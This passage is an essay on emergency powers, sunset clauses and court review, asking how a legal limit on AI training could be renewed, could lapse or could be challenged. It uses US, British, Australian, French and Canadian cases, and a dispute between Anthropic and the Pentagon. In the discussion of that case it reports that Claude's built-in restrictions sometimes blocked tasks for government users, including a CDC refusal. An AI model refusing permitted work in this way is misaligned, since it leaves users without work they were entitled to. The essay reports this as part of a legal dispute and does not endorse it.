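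We also can't easily tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused. Governments declare emergencies when they face riots, insurgencies or economic collapse, any of which can damage a democracy on its own. Suppose that one year in ten is a crisis year, that the risk of democratic decline is 12% in crisis years and 4% in calm ones, and that emergencies have no effect on that risk. If governments declare emergencies in half of the crisis years and in one calm year in 20, the risk would be about 8.2% in years with an emergency and 4.4% in years without. That is an 85% increase, all of it due to emergencies being declared more often in crisis years.

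Statistical controls can remove part of this bias, but only for pressures that someone has measured. They do little to account for leaders who already intend to weaken their democracy and declare an emergency as a first step. The emergency may help such leaders, or they may have found another way without it.

In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gets, and compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters. Among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more extra power, and the effect was worse where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected stronger powers to help governments save lives. Their best explanation for the result is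 that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

Earthquakes and storms make a better test than riots, because no government causes them in order to justify an emergency. But a country whose rulers wrote themselves generous emergency powers may also have poor hospitals and weak building codes, which would raise the death toll regardless of those powers. The finding is fairly good evidence that broad emergency powers don't make a state better at handling danger, and weaker evidence that the powers themselves cause the harm.

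Both studies cover formal emergencies or the constitutional rules for them. South Africa's two years under the Disaster Management Act were not a state of emergency under its constitution. Such comparisons are therefore little help in understanding what happens when a government enforces a limit with standing powers.

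## Expiry dates on emergency laws

Ordinary statutes can expire too, since a legislature can put a sunset clause in any law. People who propose limits on AI often offer one to answer the fear that a government will never give its new powers back. With a sunset clause, a law lapses unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that this default is the only difference between a temporary law and a permanent one, but that it matters a great deal because passing anything through a legislature is so hard.

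If a US president wants to keep a power granted by a permanent law, opponents need two thirds of both houses to repeal the law over a veto, just as they do to end an emergency. If the law has an expiry date, 218 representatives can end it by voting against renewal, or 41 senators can do so by refusing to close the debate. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the First Congress, warning that a tax law without an end date would let the president or a single house block its repeal.

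Alexander Hamilton also expected renewal votes to improve debate. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for only two years at a time, and Hamilton argued in the Federalist Papers that this limit would make legislators reconsider the army in front of their voters and give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. Legislators may pass a harsh law more readily because it is temporary, and then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

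### Powers that expired

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of its temporary powers had a two-year limit, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved the last motion in October 2021 without a count. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022. The government kept a few rules on sick pay, inquests and video court hearings for six more months.

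Those powers did expire, but by then ministers no longer wanted them. Ministers had also imposed England's lockdowns under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date.

Section 215 of the US Patriot Act is better evidence about expiry dates, because the FBI wanted to keep it. Congress passed the Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and section 215 let the FBI get secret court orders for business records in terrorism and espionage cases. Congress faced ten expiry dates for this power between 2005 and 2020 and missed two. The first lapse, in June 2015, lasted about a day, but the power lapsed again on 15 March 2020 and has not been renewed since. The House had voted 278 to 136 for a renewal before the second lapse, and the Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16 in May. The Justice Department opposed the amendments, President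 Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill.

The power did not end completely. Investigators could go on using it in cases already open, and the law fell back to an older text that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms. The FBI wanted to keep the power and lost it only when the president would not fight for it. Trump had turned against this whole body of surveillance law after the FBI used another part of it on a former adviser to his 2016 campaign.

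### Powers that legislatures keep renewing

Australia created control orders in 2005, after the London bombings. Under a control order, a court can restrict where someone goes and whom they contact, even if they have not committed a crime. The same law let police detain people briefly to prevent an attack. It set a ten-year limit, and Ferris (2023), in *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023*, lists what happened next:

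- In 2014 the government asked for ten more years, and a parliamentary committee cut this to 7 September 2018.
- In 2018 Parliament extended the powers to 7 September 2021.
- It then extended them to 7 December 2022, and again to 7 December 2023.
- The 2023 bill moved the date to 7 December 2026.

Several reviewers advised against these powers. In its report for 2011–12, the independent monitor of Australia's security laws recommended repealing both control orders and preventative detention. A review for the federal and state governments, tabled in 2013, recommended keeping control orders with more safeguards and repealing preventative detention. The federal police had still not used preventative detention by 2021. Later reviewers mostly supported renewal. The government's explanatory memorandum for one twelve-month extension gave no reason for it. When a Senate committee asked why, the attorney-general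 replied that the government needed more time to respond to an earlier review.

In 2026 the government asked for another three years, which would move the expiry date to 7 December 2029. Leeser (2026), in *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026; Second Reading*, said the opposition would not oppose the bill in the House. The opposition MP Andrew Wallace complained that the government had delayed and now expected Parliament to pass major changes with little scrutiny. On 20 November Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported that a counterterrorism bill had passed, probably this one.

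Until this year, section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) seemed to follow the same pattern. It lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

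Congress tried for two months in 2026 to renew Section 702, and failed. In April the House rejected a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that Trump had demanded, and a stopgap extended the law to 30 April (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The next day Congress instead extended the law by only six weeks. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal official from the mortgage sector, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension and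 went into recess. Section 702 lapsed for the first time at midnight on 12 June, a few hours after Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

The NSA kept collecting. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders allow it to continue until 17 March 2027. In late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said real reform had never felt so close.

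The expiry date gave opponents leverage that they would not have had over a permanent law. Congress was mostly reacting to who would run the agencies, though, and its view of the programme had not changed. This is still one of the more encouraging cases for critics who fear that a bad successor will inherit the powers behind an AI limit, because some legislators who had backed the power withdrew their support when they stopped trusting the person who would hold it.

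### Temporary powers that became ordinary law

On 21 November 1974, IRA bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people from entering Great Britain. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it, replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and voted each year on whether to continue it. Labour, which had introduced the Act, voted against renewal for years in opposition, but the Conservative majority renewed it every time. The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced it with a permanent law that covered all terrorism. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the 1974 Act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn how long it would last.

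After gunmen killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, which lets officials order house arrests and searches without a judge's approval. Under French law, an emergency can last longer than 12 days only if Parliament extends it. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency by another six months. In total, Parliament extended it six times.

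France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into the ordinary code. Officials can now confine a suspect to a town rather than a house, and a judge must approve searches. The National Assembly passed the law by 415 votes to 127. Some of these powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in July 2021.

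In the US, 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers were originally due to expire at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. Australia is now doing the same with the compulsory questioning powers of its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, which have had expiry dates since 2003. In February the parliamentary intelligence committee, the PJCIS (2026), reported on a bill that would make them permanent. Its chair said the powers were necessary and largely fit for purpose, and endorsed replacing the expiry date with a review within three years. Ette Media's *experts call proposed counter terrorism law proposals draconian* reported that the Senate had passed the bill in August.

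Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates make this problem worse. Worried legislators accept a harsher law because it is temporary, and later votes do not correct it, partly because presidents have so much influence over counterterrorism policy, so mistakes stay in place for a long time. The 14 permanent powers fit this account well. The other two fit it badly, since they kept an expiry date and Congress let both lapse in 2020. But legislators had kept that date because they already distrusted the two powers, so these cases may show little about how an expiry date would affect a power that nobody is worried about.

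It is also hard to know what legislators would have passed without the option of an expiry date. They might have refused the harshest powers, as Berman's argument implies. But after an attack like the one in 2001, which led the House to pass the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66, they might have made the same powers permanent.

### A lapse that almost nobody wanted

Starting in 2007, the US government inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The programme, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. It required them to meet security standards, and officials checked workers' names against a terrorism watchlist.

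Congress had put an expiry date on the programme and renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. The Senate can skip days of procedure on a bill only if no senator objects, and Rand Paul objected. The programme expired on 28 July, and inspectors lost the power to enter the plants. Two years later Congress had still not restored that power.

A regime for AI could look a lot like the chemical programme. Inspectors might have a similar number of sites to visit, in this case data centres, and the law would probably come with an expiry date to reassure critics. But the chemical programme had far broader support than an AI limit is likely to have.

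Congress can still repair a lapse in chemical security law. Inspectors could return to the plants and find most of the same tanks and fences, and nobody has shown that the gap led to an attack. But during a month's lapse in an AI limit, a developer with 96,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Reviving the law would not recover the model's weights if the developer had already published them.

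### What makes a renewal vote more than a ritual

Section 215 allows an unusually clear comparison, because Congress voted on the same power before and after learning how the government used it. In May 2011, Congress renewed the power for four years, by 250 votes to 153 in the House and 72 to 23 in the Senate. Few members understood that the NSA was using it to collect records of nearly every American's phone calls. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the collection in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate, ending the bulk collection.

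Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* credits the expiry date for the law, because the leaks alone had not produced one in two years and the programme might otherwise have continued. That seems right, but the date had achieved little in 2011. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information, and the 2011 vote is a good example, since the information came from a leak instead. A law limiting AI would need to require this information, for instance by having inspectors publish how many sites they visited, how often they looked at the content of customers' work and how many violations they found.

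An independent report helps only if the government has to respond to it. In a 2012 study of the Australian laws, Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded that expiry dates do little unless a serious review comes first. Australia has had plenty of reviews since then. In March 2023 the security-law monitor recommended abolishing orders that keep convicted terrorists in detention after their sentences end, and wrote that these laws had made Australia "a coarser and harsher society". According to *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (Rowland and Burke, 2026), the government tabled its formal response more than three years later, on the day it introduced the 2026 bill. That bill extended the orders, which were due to expire in December 2026, by three years. An AI law could require the government to respond months before the vote on renewal, and end the power early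 if it did not.

Separate votes matter because legislators will keep a bad power to save a good one. In the Coronavirus Act votes, the House of Commons could only keep or end all the temporary powers together, so a member who wanted to end the detention powers had to vote against sick pay too. Australia extended the expiry date on three kinds of cyber warrant in a bill that also covered drug offences and policing at a new Sydney airport, according to the Parliament of Australia. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to revive section 702 inside the annual US defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legislators should therefore vote separately on the power to inspect data centres and the power to monitor researchers.

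Short expiry periods are less useful than they sound. Britain voted every year on whether to renew the 1974 Act and its successors, yet they lasted 26 years, and Australia's twelve-month extension only allowed time for paperwork. Ten-year periods are worse, because a whole generation of legislators may never consider whether to renew the law. When Australia first renewed ASIO's questioning powers, in 2006, it replaced a three-year limit with a ten-year one.

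Ackerman's rising majorities would make habitual renewal much harder but accidents more likely. In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), the legal scholar Antonios Kouroutakis defends these clauses as a way for parliaments to recover some of the control they lose in a crisis. This works only if parliaments want that control back. In Australia both main parties have supported the powers, so the need to win a vote has hardly restrained the government.

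### Choosing a date for an AI limit

A strict expiry clause protects people against permanent powers by ending any power that Congress doesn't renew, whether Congress rejected it or forgot it. Suppose a limit has to last 30 years, and at each expiry date there is a 10% chance that the legislature fails to renew it for reasons unrelated to its merits. That is half the rate at which Congress missed its deadlines for section 215. Suppose also that each renewal is independent of the others.

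| Renewal every | Renewals in 30 years | Chance that none fails by accident | Average wait before an unwanted power comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29 | 5% | 6 months |
| 3 years | 9 | 39% | 18 months |
| 5 years | 5 | 59% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 2 | 81% | 5 years |

The 10% is a guess, and a legislature might be more careful with a law about human extinction than with one about business records. But every row should worry someone who thinks a single lapse could be fatal. In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) uses the history of section 702 to defend expiry dates and answers the objection that Congress is too dysfunctional for them, though that objection has been stronger since June 2026.

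Opponents can also make a law lapse on purpose. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004. The Senate had voted 52 to 47 that March to extend it, but the extension was an amendment to another bill, which then failed. AI companies would have far more money at stake than gun makers did.

The most promising solution is to let the enforcement powers expire but keep the prohibition. Training a model above the limit would stay illegal under ordinary law, while the powers to inspect without suspicion, demand customer records or question researchers would each expire on a set date. If one lapsed, police could still investigate a suspected violation with a search warrant, and a large company with shareholders and thousands of employees would probably keep obeying the law. *After the sunset* finds that temporary laws can affect behaviour even after they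 expire. A secret project would be harder to catch without routine inspections. Critics could also object that the permanent ban is what they most want to end. Since the expiry dates would not apply to the ban, the law would need to set a condition for ending it.

Another option is to let existing approvals outlast the law. When section 702 lapsed, its existing court orders gave Congress nine months to reconsider. An AI law could likewise let inspection warrants run for up to a year after expiry. But the executive would then keep a power Congress has stopped authorising, and legislators would feel less pressure to decide. By late November, Congress had used five of the nine months without renewing or reforming section 702.

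A lapse could also bring a weaker rule into force, as it did for section 215. If the power to monitor training expired, owners of large clusters might still have to register their chips. Registration would preserve the list of sites, which would take the longest to rebuild.

Finally, the law could guarantee a vote in both houses by simple majority, with no delay and no unrelated amendments. This would very likely have saved the chemical programme. But either house could still change its own rules to avoid the vote, as House leaders did over the Canadian tariffs. Also, 41 senators could no longer block a renewal, and their power to do so is a large part of what made the expiry date a threat to the executive.

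These measures work well together, and the most important is to separate the ban from the powers used to enforce it, so that only the powers can expire. If a limit depended on an agreement with China and the American ban had a fixed end date, Beijing would know when to be ready to race, and American companies would know when to have their chips in place. If only the inspectors' powers might lapse on a set date, both would have much less to plan for.

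## What courts can stop, and how fast

An expiry date doesn't help opponents of an order until that date arrives, but a company or person can sue as soon as the order harms them. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official act is lawful and can annul it if it isn't. Judges reviewing emergency measures have asked whether any law grants the power, whether the emergency still exists, whether the measure restricts rights more than necessary, and whether the government had good grounds to declare an emergency. They are most comfortable with the first question because they can answer it without deciding how serious the danger is.

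### Whether any law grants the power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No statute allowed this, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided not to. Fifty-five days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, and he gave the mills back the same day.

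Justice Jackson warned in this case that emergency powers would kindle emergencies, and he set out a scale for presidential power that judges still use. A president is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weaker when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has refused. If Congress voted down a bill to halt AI training and a president then imposed the same halt by decree, the president would be in the weakest position.

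In February 2026, the Supreme Court ended President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to the American Society of International Law, they were up to 25% on Canadian and Mexican goods, up to 145% on certain Chinese goods and at least 10% on nearly everything else. The justices held by 6 to 3 that IEEPA grants no power to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). They did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies.

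IEEPA lets a president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. That would probably cover selling access to a model abroad. To stop an American company from training a model on its own chips, the government would have to find some foreign interest in the project, such as a foreign investor's stake.

These rulings restrain a president who acts without authorisation from Congress. They would not protect anyone from a harsh limit that Congress passed, since Congress could have authorised the steel seizure or the tariffs.

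### Whether the emergency still exists

Congress imposed rent controls in Washington in 1919 because the war had filled the city with government workers, and it kept extending them. The owners of the Chastleton apartment building sued over a 1922 order that cut their rents. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law resting on an emergency can lose its force when the emergency ends, and that judges may examine the facts for themselves. He thought the housing shortage had passed by 1924, but he sent the case back to a lower court to find out what conditions were in 1922.

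The Court was more generous in *Woods v. Miller* (1948). Congress passed a new rent law in 1947, after Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities, and a Cleveland landlord argued that the war powers behind it had run out. The justices upheld the law because the war had caused the housing shortage and the shortage continued. Jackson agreed with the result but warned that if war powers lasted as long as the effects of war, they would be "as permanent as the war debts".

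American courts have been even more reluctant to question an emergency that a president has declared. For a while in the 1970s, the legal basis for export controls was the emergency Truman had declared during the Korean War. Spawr Optical, a company that had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union, argued that this emergency had ended long before. In 1982 a federal appeals court refused to decide the point because it considered the start and end of an emergency to be political matters.

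Holmes could say that a housing shortage had eased because everyone in Washington could see it. It is much harder to see whether the danger from AI has passed, and a judge would probably accept the government's view. The law can make the judge's task easier by tying the end of the limit to a fact that outsiders can check, such as whether a named body has published a certificate. A judge could then order the limit to end without forming an opinion about AI.

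### Whether the measure goes further than it must

In 1942 the US army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen, stayed at home and was convicted. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court said it must examine racial restrictions very strictly. It then accepted the army's word that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal, and upheld his conviction 6 to 3.

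The army had claimed that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships. Government lawyers knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had contradicted this, but they did not plainly tell the justices. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983 for that reason. The Supreme Court did not call its 1944 decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided" until 2018, more than seventy years too late to help the people it affected.

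Britain's highest court handled a similar problem better in 2004. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London. Eight of the nine judges ruled against the law. One of the eight, Lord Hoffmann, wrote that the real threat to the nation "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He did not accept the government's judgment that an emergency existed, but nearly all of the eight did.

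The other judges asked whether the detentions made sense given the danger the government described, and they needed no secret evidence to see two inconsistencies. The law let a foreign suspect leave for another country, which made little sense if he was too dangerous to be free. It also left British suspects at liberty, although officials considered some of them just as dangerous.

The same method would work on some AI orders. In June 2026 a judge who knew nothing about cybersecurity could have asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick why weaker models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 were still on sale.

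But the judges in the Belmarsh case could not free anyone. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, but they cannot strike it down. The detainees had to wait until Parliament replaced detention with control orders in March 2005.

### Whether the declaration was justified

Canadian courts have gone further than American ones. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that Trudeau's government had exceeded its legal authority by declaring an emergency over the truckers' protests in February 2022. The government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to national security, or that existing laws could not deal with the blockades. The judges also ruled that ordering banks to disclose customers' property without a warrant or any specific procedure breached the right against unreasonable searches.

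The government asked the judges to defer heavily to the cabinet because it is at the top of the executive. The judges refused, according to the Toronto law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026). *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the usual response of courts in Britain and countries with similar legal systems, so the ruling was unusual.

Canadian judges can check an emergency declaration against the narrow definition of an emergency that Parliament wrote into the Emergencies Act. The US National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency, so an American judge would have no such definition to check a declaration against.

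The ruling is not final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). Government lawyers complain of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Justice Richard Mosley, who first ruled against the government, gave them some support by admitting that, at the cabinet table, "I may have agreed that it was necessary" (Canadian Lawyer, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). He decided the case in January 2024, almost two years after the emergency ended.

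### Anthropic and the "supply chain risk" label

The most relevant litigation in the US is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth gave it three days to agree, threatening otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

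Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allows. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly get into models the Pentagon was running. It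 had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that the "empty invocation" of national security does not excuse punishing critics.

In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by 2 to 1.

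The second statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system, insert unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this means hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" as merely operating or controlling something skilfully, whatever the motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent warned that, under that reading, any contractor who enforces a contract term the Pentagon dislikes would be a security risk.

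The courts also described Claude differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Judge Lin had examined one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract limits on the Pentagon's version.

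The government has a reasonable case for not buying Claude. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supported the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. But Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the May hearing that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

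On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the designation stays in force in the meantime.

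The case is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat an AI limit, since judges give the Pentagon more freedom to choose its suppliers than to shut down a private business. But it is relevant to the fear of abuse, because seven months after Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, the government was still punishing it under one statute with a court's approval.

### How long the rulings took

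| Case | Measure | Days to ruling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* | Seizure of steel mills | 55 | Steel companies |
| Anthropic, California | Ban on business with Anthropic | 181 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Washington | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain | 206 | Government (rehearing request pending) |
| *Woods* | Post-war rent control | 230 | Government |
| *TikTok v. Garland* | Law forcing the sale of TikTok | 268 | Government |
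| *Learning Resources* | Emergency tariffs | 384 | Importers |
| *Korematsu* | Removal of Japanese Americans | 960 | Government |
| Belmarsh | Detention without trial | 1,098 | Detainees |
| Canada | Emergency over truckers' protests | 1,432 | Challengers (appeal pending) |

The count starts when the government issued the order or the law took effect, except for TikTok, where it starts when President Biden signed the law. For *Korematsu*, it starts with the removal order that Fred Korematsu disobeyed. For the tariffs, it starts with the first tariff orders, issued on 1 February 2025.

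The first judges to hear these cases were often much faster. One ruled against the steel seizure after 21 days, Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic after 27, and a trade court ruled against the tariffs after 116. But higher courts suspended the steel and tariff rulings during the appeals. The government kept control of the mills, and importers paid well over $100 billion in tariffs that the Supreme Court later found unlawful.

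The June 2026 shutdown lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before any of these rulings. A government can avoid a court's judgment by using short orders, as the customer's lawsuit against that shutdown showed.

Slow courts can also be a problem for supporters of a limit. If a judge wrongly suspends it and a higher court takes six months to restore it, a large developer will have had ample time to train a forbidden model.

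Congress avoided some of this trouble with TikTok. The 2024 law gave the app's Chinese owner 270 days to sell before a ban began, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. A delay like this suits a ban on building new data centres, but not an order to switch off a dangerous model. It is also discouraging that Trump repeatedly declined to enforce the ban after taking office.

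### Whether judges defer when it matters

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the executive in an emergency because officials have better information and can act faster, while judges are bad at estimating threats. They accept that governments make mistakes in a crisis, but think judges who intervene will make more mistakes than they correct. They also see little evidence that governments make systematically worse trade-offs in emergencies than at other times.

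Their argument has particular force when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that lifting an order would cause harm L if the government is right about the danger, that keeping a needless order costs K, and that the judge thinks the government has a probability p of being right. A judge who wants to minimise expected harm keeps the order when:

p × L > (1 − p) × K

If wrongly lifting an order would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, a judge comparing expected harms should keep it whenever the government has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If the harm from wrongly lifting it is human extinction, the government would win almost every case.

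In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge banned publication, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The ban lasted about six months, until other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case.

L should be the extra harm from lifting the particular order, not the total danger. In the *Progressive* case, much of the information was already in public libraries. If other models on sale could do what Fable 5 did, switching Fable 5 back on would have added little danger, however frightening AI-assisted hacking is in general.

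David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher who has written about judges under apartheid, gives a different reply in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He describes "grey holes", cases in which courts review a measure but defer so heavily that the government can do as it likes. He considers these worse than no review, because the government gets a court's approval without having to justify itself. *Korematsu* is a good example. Dyzenhaus also points out that legislatures can create tribunals with the expertise and security clearance to examine secret claims, so the choice is not only between ordinary judges and the executive.

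Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* uses the Anthropic case to argue for a narrower rule. Judges should defer to officials who are really using their expertise, but not when the stated reason hides another one. The Supreme Court applied a similar rule in 2019 when it rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, writing that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The rule would have favoured Lin's approach in the Anthropic case, since she relied on what officials had said and done at the time.

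In *Emergency Powers for Good*, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that governments sometimes use emergency powers well and that courts should separate those uses from abuses. But every government says its purpose is good, so a test based on purpose would be weak. It would be especially weak for AI, because nobody opposes preventing extinction and the dispute would be over whether the order helps.

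The historical record does not settle whether courts can restrain governments during an emergency. In a 2005 study, Lee Epstein and colleagues compared decades of US Supreme Court cases about rights and found that the justices became less protective of rights in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war. That counts against the claim that courts always give way on security. But many famous rulings against governments came after the danger had faded, as in Canada. If judges are most willing to rule against governments once a crisis is over, they might remain reluctant for decades when nobody can declare the danger finished.

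### What blocks review of AI orders

When a federal agency acts unreasonably, people can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. Lin used that law against Hegseth. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the 1946 law, so a company that receives a letter like Lutnick's cannot challenge it in court simply by arguing that the evidence was poor.

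The company can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, for instance by punishing it for its opinions. It can also argue that officials plainly exceeded their legal powers, as the customer who sued in June did. The Supreme Court said in 2025 that this second argument rarely works, comparing it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

A company may have better protection against an emergency order than against ordinary export controls, which are exempt from review under the general law on agency decisions. That law did apply when Trump tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA in 2020. A federal judge blocked the first part of the ban 52 days after Trump's order, partly because of IEEPA's exception for informational materials, and a second judge soon blocked more of it. People who fear emergency government therefore have at least as much reason to worry about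 the review exemption in export law.

Congress can also limit where and when people sue. Only the federal appeals court in Washington may hear challenges under the second statute that Hegseth used, and companies have 60 days to file. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A single court can develop expertise, but a company that draws unsympathetic judges has almost no other recourse.

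Secret evidence is another obstacle. An order might rest on an intercepted message about a Chinese plan to steal a model, and the government will not show that message to the company. IEEPA lets officials give classified evidence to the judge alone, so nobody with a reason to challenge the evidence gets to see it.

The technical facts are hard to judge even when they are public. A judge cannot tell from a written statement whether a jailbreak is serious or whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The two descriptions of Claude in the Anthropic cases show how easily courts can work from different facts. On some of these questions the company knows more than the government, so a court that defers to officials is sometimes deferring to the side that knows less.

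### Helping judges test the evidence

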